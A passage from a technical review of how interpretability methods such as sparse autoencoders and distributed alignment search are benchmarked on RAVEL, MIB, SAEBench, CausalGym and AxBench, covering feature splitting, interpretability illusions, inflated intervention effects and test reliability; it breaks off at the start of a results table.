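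Jin and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by training ordinary BatchTopK SAEs and changing only the loss. They added a penalty for spreading a concept over features with similar directions. For each such feature, the penalty takes the square root of its summed squared activations over a batch of texts, then adds the results. If a concept appears in two texts with strengths 3 and 4, the penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5 when one feature represents it in both texts, and 3 + 4 = 7 when a different feature represents it in each. The penalty is therefore lower when the SAE uses the same feature every time. It reduced both splitting and absorption in SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma-2 2B, but the RAVEL scores stayed about the same.

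This counts against absorption as the main cause, but none of these experiments measured absorption for the attributes that RAVEL tests. The absorption test checks only whether features for the first letter of a word fail on some words. An SAE that has improved on this test could still absorb a continent feature into features for individual cities.

Jin and colleagues' SAEs did improve on another *SAEBench* test, which limits how many features can be deleted. The test starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, so it confuses gender with profession. The experimenter deletes a small set of gender-related features and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising the profession. Splitting a concept across several features hurts here because some of them will fall outside the set. Splitting can therefore matter for a researcher who wants to work with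 20 features, even if a mask with no limit can get around it.

Makelov and colleagues saw an extreme form of splitting. Two names in a sentence can appear in only two orders, but the SAEs typically spread this information over ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small group of sentences with nothing obvious in common. SAEs from other training runs and training sets produced similar groups more often than expected by chance, so overfitting does not fully explain the splitting. In a toy model with two clusters of points, an SAE with many randomly placed features reached a lower loss than the ideal SAE with one feature per cluster. Minimizing the training loss can therefore lead to a description that people find less useful.

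SAEs may also do worse because too few of their features are active at once. *SAEBench* found that SAEs with more than 400 active features per vector scored best on its version of RAVEL, while researchers usually train SAEs to use between 20 and 200. *SAEBench* suggests that a tight limit forces several concepts into one feature. If so, the sparsity that makes an SAE easy for people to read also makes it worse at controlling each concept separately.

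### Larger dictionaries and other training text

A larger dictionary is evidently not enough to fix SAEs' poor performance. Vafaii and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 16,000 to about 524,000 features, and the scores of the ordinary SAE types barely improved. *SAEBench* found that absorption generally gets worse as the dictionary grows, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

More training text doesn't seem to help much either. The Gemma Scope SAE had 160 times as much training data as the BatchTopK SAE but scored less than one point higher, though the comparison is rough because they are different types of SAE. *SAEBench* also tracked two types of SAE during training on 500 million tokens, and most of its measures were close to their final level within the first 50 million.

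However, the kind of text an SAE is trained on can matter a great deal. Makelov and colleagues trained one group of SAEs on sentences from the name task and another on general web text. Changing an attribute required editing far fewer features with the first group. An SAE for general text has to represent many kinds of content, from recipes to computer code, and only some of its features were active on the name sentences. This may be one reason public SAEs do poorly on MIB's narrow tasks. It is a less convincing explanation for RAVEL, because Huang and colleagues trained their SAE on sentences about the same kinds of entities and it still scored no better than an intervention with no effect.

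Even an SAE trained on the right text can miss a concept. One of GPT-2 Small's attention heads uses both the answer name and the repeated name, and removing either one changes the model's preference by about the same amount. But across a wide range of settings, the SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained at this point in the model had features for many of the answer names but few of the repeated names, a problem they call feature occlusion.

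Makelov and colleagues suspected that the SAEs learned few features for repeated names because the vectors for the answer names are slightly longer. They retrained the SAEs after subtracting part of the answer-name vectors from the data, and the more they subtracted, the more features for repeated names appeared. An SAE can lower its reconstruction error more by describing large components than small ones, whether or not the model relies on them more. The experiment is good evidence that a dictionary can lack a concept the model uses, though it covers only one attention head in a small model.

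The Apollo SAEs scored well below neurons in Chaudhary and Geiger's test, even though they were also trained on their effect on the model's output. They were trained to preserve the output when the whole vector is rebuilt, which doesn't require separate features for country and continent.

### Reading overlapping features

BeFOND's result suggests another explanation, which is that ordinary SAEs are bad at detecting which features are present. Their encoders compute each feature's activation in one step from a fixed direction, which can give false readings when two dictionary entries overlap.

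Suppose the first entry points along (1, 0) and the second along (0.8, 0.6), both with length 1. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the hidden vector is (1, 0). Projecting it onto the two directions gives 1 for the first feature and 0.8 for the second, even though the second is absent. A higher threshold would remove the false reading, but it would also remove weak readings that are correct.

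Instead of using an encoder, BeFOND estimates the probability that each feature is present and revises all the estimates over several steps. Once the first feature accounts for the vector, the evidence for the second falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, when entries overlap, the usual one-step encoder cannot compute the correct probability for every input. BeFOND also learns rare features faster. An ordinary training step changes a feature in proportion to how often it is active, so a feature present in one vector out of a thousand is learned very slowly, and BeFOND corrects for this.

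With the largest dictionary, BeFOND scored 7.9 points higher than BatchTopK on *SAEBench*'s version of RAVEL, closing about two thirds of the gap to the supervised method's 87. BeFOND learned its dictionary without concept labels or interventions and used them only to select features, so the improvement can't come from supervision. Revising the estimates over several steps can't explain it alone either. Vafaii and colleagues tested a method that does this but learns its dictionary with a standard optimiser, and it scored 68.5, lower than BatchTopK.

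BeFOND's score also kept rising as the dictionary grew, from 78.6 with about 16,000 features to 82.7 with about 524,000. A larger dictionary may therefore help if the training method can fill it with useful features. These are the developers' own results for one layer of one model, and BeFOND needs more computation than an ordinary SAE. Still, they are the best evidence so far that much of the gap comes from current SAE training methods, and that learning without labels can do considerably better.

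### Comparisons with random baselines

A mask can sometimes get a decent score from meaningless features, especially when there are thousands to select from. A random baseline shows how much of an SAE's score comes from what it has learned.

Makelov and colleagues froze some SAEs' dictionary directions at their random starting values and trained only the rest of each SAE. These SAEs were much worse at changing attributes than ordinary SAEs trained on the same name sentences, so the learned directions matter there. But they did about as well as SAEs trained on general web text. The comparison is a little unfair to the web-text SAEs, because the SAEs with random directions had encoders trained on the task. It is still a poor result for the general-purpose SAEs that most researchers download and use.

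The results for city attributes in MIB support the same conclusion. For the continent attribute in Gemma-2, SAE features score barely higher than Muratore and Mathis's random subspace. That baseline has no mask, so a fairer one would train a mask over a dictionary of random directions. Running it on RAVEL would show how much of a score like 75 comes from the mask.

*SAEBench* used a different baseline, in which SAEs are trained normally but on a language model with random weights. It compared SAEs trained on Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a copy of the same model before any training. The SAEs for the trained model were much better at detecting labelled concepts with a few features. Those for the untrained model did no better than reading the model's hidden vectors directly.

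Another measure had a language model describe each feature from texts that activate it, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The descriptions worked only slightly better for the trained model than for the untrained one. A feature can therefore have an accurate description without showing anything that the model has learned. The comparison didn't include RAVEL, which would make little sense here because an untrained model can't name the country a city is in.

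### Concepts that nobody thought to test

RAVEL and MIB start with a concept a researcher has already chosen. DAS does too, because training it requires a desired answer for every swap. A researcher checking whether a model represents something unexpected, such as a hidden goal or a bias in judging job applicants, can't prepare training pairs for every possibility.

An SAE needs no such pairs, so the researcher can look through its features for anything surprising. RAVEL does not measure this benefit. *SAEBench*'s version tests six attributes, while an SAE may have hundreds of thousands of features, and *SAEBench* acknowledges that tests with known concepts examine only a fraction of them. A method that finds a thousand real concepts outside the test but isolates the country attribute poorly would get a low score.

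DAS and similar methods depend heavily on earlier discoveries. Makelov and colleagues, for example, could build the supervised dictionary for the name task because previous researchers had worked out that GPT-2 Small represents the two names and their order. They stress that many other choices of attributes would have described the model badly. They also admit that their tests may be unfair to SAEs, since an SAE might divide the computation in a different but equally valid way.

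There is some evidence that SAEs can do this job. The SAE features that Makelov and colleagues examined for the name task matched the known functions of the attention heads and suggested several details that earlier work hadn't reported. In *SAEBench*, descriptions of SAE features predicted new activations much better than descriptions of neurons or principal components did. This helps someone who has to read through a dictionary, although the results from the untrained model show that a good description doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful.

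Some of the weaknesses in this section also affect discovery, though. The SAEs that missed the repeated names failed to find a concept that the model was using, which is what a search for unknown concepts is meant to find. If a dictionary has no feature for deception, the model may still represent it. When researchers do find a possible new concept with an SAE, they still have to intervene on the feature to find out whether the model uses it.

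Once a researcher has found a concept with an SAE, they can collect examples of it and train DAS to find a more precise feature. A benchmark for the discovery step would require hiding a set of known concepts in a model, then comparing how many of them researchers find with an SAE and how many they find in the same time without one.

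## Can a method score well without finding what the model uses?

DAS looks for directions that produce the desired answers when their values are swapped. Some directions can do this even though the model doesn't use them in its ordinary runs. A method could therefore get a high score in RAVEL or MIB without finding what the model uses.

### A direction that opens an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network small enough to check the problem by hand. It takes one number, *x*, computes three neurons from it, and returns *x*:

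neurons = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × first neuron + 2 × second neuron + 1 × third neuron

The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output if it ever changed, but it is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output. Suppose the original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 5:

| What we swap | Neurons after the swap | Output |
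|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The diagonal between the first and second neurons | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| All three neurons | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Swapping only the first neuron (disconnected) or the second (dormant) doesn't change the output, but swapping along the diagonal between them changes it to 5. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71, 0), is (2, 2, 0). The swap therefore moves half of the disconnected neuron's variation into the dormant one. From the outputs alone, we can't distinguish this direction from the third neuron.

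The MLPs in a transformer have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 internal numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the order of the two names in the sentence about Mary and John. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream just after it.

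The table shows what share of the model's lead for the right name each swap removed on average. At 100% the lead is gone, and above that the model scores the repeated name higher. The number in brackets is the share of swaps after which the model chose the repeated name.

| What they swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
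| The whole vector | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

(No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows. There, "disconnected" means that the three attention heads known to copy the right name ignore it.)

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and swapping the whole vector slightly strengthens the original answer. Memorisation can't explain this result, because the test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A successful swap in an MLP is therefore poor evidence that the MLP has learned anything about the order of the names.

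They recommend running DAS on the residual stream instead, because information can't bypass it the way it can bypass an MLP. RAVEL's first comparison and most of MIB's variable track use the residual stream, so they are less prone to this problem.

### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call a result like the one in the MLP an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for illusions also rules out good explanations.

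They use the same small network. Everyone agrees that its third neuron, the direction (0, 0, 1), carries the input. Removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along the remainder raises the output only from 1 to 1.8. This test would therefore classify the third neuron as an illusion too.

But the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45, which makes the swap weaker. If we stretch it to length 1, the output is 5. The diagonal direction behaves the same way, giving 2.6 when shortened and 5 when stretched. According to the reply, stretching should increase the loss of effect, but here it removes the loss. So the test either rejects both directions or accepts both in this network.

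Makelov and colleagues already acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small network, because rotating the three neurons can make the diagonal the direction that carries the input. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden activations with the residual stream, which they consider separate parts with different roles.

The evidence from GPT-2 is more important. Wu and colleagues interpret an accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything, and they often get much higher values with DAS, such as 85% in a study of a larger model. They also point out that the right name can lose much of its lead without changing the model's answer. For example, a swap that lowers the name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the lead. Makelov and colleagues argue that half the lead is a lot for one component, since three such components together would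 change the answer.

A second experiment used facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Swaps along the learned directions often did change the answer, but Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A serious weakness, which Wu and colleagues point out, is that such a direction only has to return the other fact's answer and may not work for any other landmark.

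The two groups agree on the measurements for the name task. When Wu and colleagues repeated them, they got an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about how to interpret a path that is active only during an intervention. The MLP could contain two signals about the names that normally cancel out, and a swap along one direction would stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as an interesting discovery about the network's hidden causal structure.

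Makelov and colleagues have the better argument about how the model completes ordinary sentences, because a path that is inactive on those sentences can't cause its answers. But their example doesn't show that high benchmark scores are illusory, because a direction with an accuracy of 4% would score badly in both RAVEL and MIB.

### CausalGym scores the size of an effect

In the residual stream, copying only the component along the learned direction removed 140.7% of the lead, while copying the whole vector removed 123.6%. This is odd, because copying the whole vector also copies that component.

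The same thing happens throughout *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark that compares seven methods on 29 tasks about grammar. Its models are Pythia language models of nine sizes. In a task about agreement, for example, the original sentence might begin "The senator" and need the verb "walks", while the counterfactual begins "The senators" and needs "walk". The score is a log odds ratio:

score = log(P(counterfactual answer) / P(original answer)) after the swap − the same quantity before the swap

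Suppose the model gives "walk" a probability of 0.1 and "walks" 0.6 before the swap, then 0.5 and 0.2 after it. The score is log(0.5/0.2) − log(0.1/0.6) = 0.92 + 1.79 = 2.71. If the swap had raised "walk" to 0.9 and lowered "walks" to 0.01, the score would be 6.29. Both swaps would count as equally successful under accuracy.

DAS gets the best scores, but it trains on the model's outputs, so it might learn to produce almost any answers it is given. *CausalGym* therefore includes control tasks with arbitrary labels. A method's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. A method that shifts the output as far towards arbitrary answers as towards the real ones has a selectivity of zero.

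*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) re-examined the published figures and found that measuring selectivity changes the comparison considerably. DAS's ordinary score is typically two to three times that of swapping the whole vector, but on selectivity DAS is ahead on the median task only in the two smallest models, which have 14 and 31 million parameters.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code passes the token positions of the two sentences in the wrong order, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. When the order is corrected, the scores of simple methods such as probes rise to about that of the whole vector on these tasks. DAS still scores higher than every other method on all 19 tasks in each of the five models they retested.

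### How training inflates an effect

A swap along one direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector if the rest of the vector pushes the output back. Let Δ be the difference between the counterfactual and original hidden vectors, and let *w* contain the output's sensitivity to each neuron. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the effect of a swap along a direction *d* of length 1 is approximately:

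effect = (*d* · *w*)(*d* · Δ)

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to the direction, and the second is how much the two runs differ along it. The formula is exact in a linear network. In the earlier small network, *w* is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is (4, 0, 4), so swapping the whole vector changes the output by *w* · Δ = 4, from 1 to 5.

The direction halfway between *w* and Δ is (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). A swap along it gives the neurons (3.0, 2.5, 4.3) and an output of 9.3. The change is 8.3, more than twice the effect of replacing the input itself. The effects of swaps along three perpendicular directions add up to the effect of swapping the whole vector, so the other two directions must together contribute 4 − 8.3 = −4.3. The halfway direction has a larger effect because it leaves out the part of the swap that would reduce the effect, not because it isolates the input better than the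 third neuron does.

The largest effect that one direction can have depends on the angle θ between *w* and Δ:

largest effect / effect of the whole vector = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. In the small network, the angle between them is about 72° and the ratio is 2.1. At 90°, swapping the whole vector has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still has one. The illusion has this same geometry, with a disconnected part and a dormant part.

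DAS usually trains with cross-entropy on the desired answer. Suppose swapping the whole vector gives that answer a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. A direction that raises the probability to 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, so training favours that direction even though the model's own hidden vector never produces an effect that strong.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this first at the last token of the last layer. The model computes its next word from the vector there, so replacing the whole vector has exactly the same effect as running the counterfactual text. They used 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Intervening on a single DAS direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole vector in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect in each model was 1.6 to 3.0 times that of replacing the whole vector.

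They then retrained from the same starting directions, changing only the loss, which became the squared difference between the swap's effect and the effect of changing the text. After retraining, the two effects typically differed by only 3%. This is strong evidence that the excess comes from the training objective.

In earlier layers, replacing one vector transfers only part of the effect of changing the text, because the model can also use information from the other tokens. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B has to summarise the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" as good or bad. At "cherished" in layer 10, replacing the whole vector has about a tenth of the effect of switching to a negative review, while a swap along the DAS direction has 86% of that effect.

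Most of the extra effect in this example comes from changes in attention patterns. The DAS direction makes a later attention head attend much more to "cherished" than it normally would. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention patterns at their original values, the direction's effect fell from 86% to 9%.

They repeated the comparison at 18,221 locations in six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole vector at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output although swapping the whole vector had no clear positive effect, even in combination with one other part of the sentence. These effects are mostly small; the median is 4% of the effect of changing the text. A map of where DAS succeeds could still suggest that the model uses information at places where it doesn't.

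Inside the network, squared error has the same problem as cross-entropy when its target is the full effect of changing the text. One location often carries only part of that effect, so training toward all of it leads to effects larger than the whole vector's. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the whole vector's effect at each location as the target, the result stayed close to that effect.

The experiments inside the network used only one direction at a time, whereas DAS in RAVEL mostly did best with 512 or 2,048 directions. At the last layer, the excess persisted with up to 64 directions. It must eventually disappear as more directions are added, since swapping along every direction replaces the whole vector, but we don't know how large it is with as many directions as RAVEL and MIB use.

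### What accuracy can hide

RAVEL and most of MIB's variable track score answers as right or wrong, so their scores don't always show when a learned direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole vector. If replacing the whole vector produces the desired answer every time, a learned direction can have three times the effect and still get the same accuracy. If replacing the whole vector sometimes fails, a larger effect can turn wrong answers into right ones.

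Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, at the last layer, DAS had a larger effect than the whole vector in 1,103 cases, but significantly higher accuracy in only 555 of them. In another 317, both got every test pair right. Inside the network, DAS had a larger effect at 16,489 locations and significantly higher accuracy at 8,800 of them. At those 8,800 locations, the median accuracy was 33% for DAS and 16% for the whole vector. They conclude that two directions with equal accuracy can differ in how much of their effect the network itself produces, and that accuracy alone can't distinguish them.

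This doesn't mean that DAS's lead in RAVEL and MIB is mostly inflation. In these experiments, the desired answer was always the counterfactual text's own answer, so replacing the whole vector was a suitable reference. RAVEL's Cause score is based on the same kind of answer and could be inflated in the same way. But RAVEL also tests whether other attributes stay unchanged, and replacing the whole vector is supposed to fail that test. For MIB's carry variable, the desired answer is neither text's own answer, such as 32 for "17+25=". Pushing the model harder towards the counterfactual's answer, 77, would lower the score.

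MIB's test on indirect object identification is also less vulnerable, because it compares the model's lead with a predicted value, so an effect that is too large or too small increases the error.

For other MIB tasks, a researcher could compare a method's accuracy with that of the whole vector on pairs where both should give the same answer. If a DAS feature changes "Europe" to "Asia" more often than the whole vector does, one possible explanation is that the model also stores the old continent at other tokens. Replacing the whole vector may then not be enough to change the answer, while the learned direction has a large enough effect to override the other copies. The direction would be useful for controlling the model, but its higher accuracy wouldn't show that it represents the continent especially well.

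### When the featurizer does the computing

Unlike a rotation, which only mixes a vector's coordinates linearly, a non-linear featurizer can compute new quantities from them. In the extreme case, the match with the causal model can come from the featurizer rather than the network.

Take the network from the probing example again, whose units hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k* and *k*. Its first unit failed the interchange test because the network outputs only the second. Now we use a featurizer that subtracts the first unit from the second, and whose inverse adds it back:

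1. For the original input (1, 2, 3), the units are (3, 6, 3) and the features are (3, 3, 3).
2. For the counterfactual input (4, 5, 6), the units are (9, 15, 6) and the features are (9, 6, 6).
3. Swapping the first feature gives (9, 3, 3).
4. The inverse converts this to the units (9, 12, 3), and the network outputs 12.

In step 4, the inverse featurizer adds 9 and 3, and the network only returns the result. Since 12 is the expected answer, the network now appears to compute *i* + *j* first and then add *k*. This featurizer is linear, because the causal model only adds, but it isn't a rotation. No rotation of the three units would pass the test on all inputs.

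Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If the featurizer can be any invertible function, it can match any network perfectly to any algorithm, under assumptions that they consider reasonable. The two main ones are:

- **Input-injectivity.** Different inputs produce different hidden vectors, so each vector contains enough information to identify its input.
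- **Output-surjectivity.** Every output that the network can give corresponds to some hidden vector, so the featurizer can produce any answer by choosing the right vector.

The algorithm and the network must also give the same ordinary answers on the inputs in question. Under these assumptions, a powerful enough featurizer can identify the input from the hidden vector and compute the value of every variable in the algorithm. After a swap, its inverse can select a hidden vector that makes the network give the expected answer, even if the network doesn't follow the algorithm.

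The experiments suggest the problem can arise in practice. Sutter and colleagues repeated the original DAS experiment on comparing pairs of objects. With rotations, the first layer had matched the hypothesised algorithm more easily than later layers, but this difference disappeared with more flexible featurizers, which also reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights.

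On indirect object identification, they reached 100% accuracy with randomly initialised Pythia language models. They also found good matches in the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, because the networks don't give the algorithm's answers on their own.

As the model was trained, simpler featurizers became sufficient for a perfect match. A featurizer's accuracy may therefore be informative if we also know how complex the featurizer had to be.

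Sutter and colleagues describe the resulting choice as a dilemma. There is good evidence that models store some concepts non-linearly, so a method limited to linear features may miss them. But if we allow any non-linear function, a perfect score gives us no information about the model, and there is no principled way to decide how much non-linearity to allow.

### What this means for the non-linear entries to MIB

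The non-linear entries described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* scored about 10 points higher than DAS on city attributes. The theorem doesn't make these gains meaningless, because it applies to arbitrarily powerful functions, while the entries use a small network or only tanh, and the small network may not be active at test time. The theorem also proves only that a perfect featurizer exists, not that training on a limited set of cities will find one that works on others.

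New entities should be a good test for facts such as which continent a city is on. A model with random weights has no information about an unfamiliar city's continent, so even a very flexible featurizer would have to guess. But in indirect object identification, the sentence contains everything needed to find the right name. A random network's hidden vectors can preserve that information, and a featurizer can learn a rule that works on new sentences.

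A useful control for the city entries would be to assign each city an arbitrary continent and train the same featurizer to switch between these labels. Success on its training cities would show that it is flexible enough to memorise them. An advantage over DAS that remained on new cities would then be much better evidence of a non-linear feature in the model.

### Proposed restrictions

The general theorem doesn't apply if only linear features are allowed, but a single direction can still produce an inflated effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest that causal abstraction should also require an effect that the network itself produces at the location. They leave open how to build this condition into the theory.

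Another proposal is to change the training objective. Bao and colleagues (2026) developed a version of DAS that is trained to reproduce all the next-word probabilities from the counterfactual run, instead of making one answer as likely as possible. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, its median effects at the last layer were 0.91 to 1.06 times the effect of changing the text, so it largely removed the inflation there.

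The method worked less well in earlier layers. It still changed the output at 3,720 of the 4,630 locations where the whole vector had no clear positive effect. This makes sense because the method's target is the output for the complete counterfactual text, even at a token that normally contributes nothing to that output.

A third option is to check whether a swap creates hidden vectors that the model would never produce on real inputs. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Grant and colleagues (2026) distinguish harmless vectors of this kind from ones that activate hidden pathways. Limiting the size of the change would not catch the second kind. A swap along one direction never moves a hidden vector farther than the distance between the two original vectors, but it can still activate an unused pathway.

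### Which safeguard catches which failure

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New entities and sentences | A feature that memorised its training examples | An unused path or an inflated effect that works for every example |
| Isolation tests, such as RAVEL's Iso score | A feature that also carries other concepts or copies the whole answer | A feature that changes only the right concept, but through an unused path |
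| Control tasks with arbitrary labels | A method flexible enough to learn almost any labels | Whether the model uses the feature at a particular location |
| Models with random weights | A method that succeeds without anything the model learned | An inflated effect on top of something the model did learn |
| Comparison with the whole vector | An effect larger than the model produces at that location | Whether a direction with a normal-sized effect is the right one |

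Testing on new entities is necessary but not sufficient to show that a method has found what the model uses. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction also had an effect on new names and sentences. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, DAS still had an inflated effect on RAVEL's test prompts in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could have a larger effect than the whole vector. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction or template, so more varied tests may detect more of these inflated effects.

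A flexible featurizer that does the computing itself could also pass isolation tests. The theorem allows a perfect match on every intervention in the causal model, including those that should leave the answer unchanged.

Muratore and Mathis's random subspace can't replace a test on a model with random weights, because the subspace's directions are untrained. To measure how much the method's training alone can add to its score, we would have to train DAS or a non-linear featurizer on a model that has not learned the task. This is easiest for tasks like indirect object identification, because MIB and RAVEL discard examples that a model gets wrong, which would leave an untrained model with almost no usable examples about cities.

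By contrast, comparing a method with the whole vector takes little compute. The full procedure that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend takes at most five extra runs of the model for each test pair and requires no training. It includes a run with fixed attention patterns, to check whether the feature works mainly by changing which positions later tokens attend to.

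## Do the rankings hold in repeated tests and in other uses?

RAVEL's first comparison and MIB's published scores come from single runs, so repeating them could change the rankings. Even a method that consistently ranks first at interchange interventions may be a poor choice for other uses, such as controlling what a model writes.

### Repeating a test on the same SAE

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the tests in *SAEBench*, which he helped to develop:

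- the version of RAVEL with a trained mask
- automatic interpretation, which checks how well a language model's descriptions of features predict where they are active
- sparse probing, which predicts a label, such as a person's profession, from a few features
- sae-probes, which does the same with 113 datasets instead of five
- spurious correlation removal (SCR), which deletes features to stop a classifier from confusing gender with profession
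- targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which deletes the features for one profession and checks that only the classifier for that profession gets worse

Chanin ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. Only the random seed changed, so any difference between runs is noise in the test. From the standard deviation of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each can separate them:

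smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × standard deviation ≈ 3.93 × standard deviation

The √2 accounts for noise in both scores. The 2.78 would be 1.96 if the standard deviation were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate. These are some of the results, in percentage points:

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 70.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
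| RAVEL, Cause | 67.6 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| RAVEL, Iso | 73.6 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 80.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Automatic interpretation | 83.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 17.4 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 9.4 | 2.1 | 8.3 |

The Disentangle score is the average of Cause and Iso, but it varies far less across runs than either. Its standard deviation is 0.1 points, whereas it would be about 1.3 if the errors in Cause and Iso were independent. The errors must therefore nearly cancel. Presumably the mask swaps more features in some runs than in others, which changes more of the target answers but also more of the answers that should stay the same.

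BeFOND's lead of 7.9 points over BatchTopK on this test is therefore much too large to be noise from the test itself. Its leads on Cause (8.1) and Iso (7.8) are only just large enough to rule out such noise, but both scores rose, so BeFOND did not simply trade one for the other. The gap of less than a point between BatchTopK and the Gemma Scope SAE is harder to interpret. On a second SAE, with about 16,000 features, the standard deviation of Disentangle was 0.3, which would make the smallest reliable difference 1.2 points.

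### Training the SAE again

A developer who trains an SAE twice gets two different dictionaries, which adds another source of variation. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed in how many nested dictionaries they used at each training step. He trained each variant from three random seeds and tested it at several points during training. He then divided the variation in each score into three parts:

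| RAVEL score | Share due to the variant | Share due to the training seed | Share due to the point in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Iso | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Cause | 2% | 17% | 81% |

In simulations with pure noise, the first share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 20%, including Disentangle. Still, the variant with the best Disentangle score was not the same for all three seeds, and the variant with the best Cause score was different for each seed. The four variants may also be nearly equal in quality, in which case no test could rank them reliably.

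RAVEL is better at telling SAEs apart when they differ more. Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 50 or 100 active features. Their Disentangle scores varied 2.6 times as much as the noise between checkpoints. The ratio was about 1 or less for Cause and Iso, and 14 for reconstruction error. The Disentangle score can therefore help show that one type of SAE is better than another, but testing a small change to the training recipe requires several training runs.

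### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

A test can give consistent results and still give high scores to poor SAEs. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial vectors built from 16,384 known features. Sparse probing generally gave higher scores to SAEs that had recovered more of the true features. TPP scores, at the usual setting, barely correlated with how well an SAE had recovered them. SCR ranked a perfect SAE, made from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On real SAEs, both SCR and TPP scores often fell as training continued.

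Chanin recommends against using either test. Jin and colleagues' SAEs improved on one of them, SCR, when a new penalty reduced feature splitting, so that improvement is now weak evidence that less splitting makes an SAE more useful.

RAVEL can't be checked in this way, because artificial vectors contain no facts about cities. But Chanin ran it on an SAE with random weights, which had about as many active features as the original. The Disentangle score fell from 69.7 to 29.1, so a trained mask can't get a good score from just any dictionary. The control is imperfect, though, because an intervention with no effect would score about 50. The random SAE probably scored lower than that because its reconstruction destroyed most of the vector's information about the city. Adding the reconstruction error back would remove this problem.

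The audit compares SAEs only with each other, so it doesn't measure how much DAS's scores vary. Its RAVEL results cover only Gemma-2 2B because *SAEBench* has no RAVEL data for other models.

### AxBench tests detection and steering

Steering means changing a model's hidden vectors as it generates text, so that the text incorporates a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of methods on steering and on detecting whether a text contains a concept. It used the chat versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, with two layers in each model and 500 concepts per layer.

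GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that express each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The supervised methods got 144 labelled examples per concept, half of them without it. The simplest of these methods, difference-in-means (DiffMean), subtracts one average hidden vector from another:

*w* = average over texts with the concept − average over texts without it

To steer, it adds a multiple of *w* to the hidden vector at every token. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, also uses a single direction, trained both to detect the concept and to make the model generate the example texts. SAEs steer with the dictionary direction of one feature.

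For steering, GPT-4o mini gave each response a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5, and a response with any score of 0 gets 0. The table shows the averages over the four layers. The detection score is the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

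| Method | Detection | Steering |
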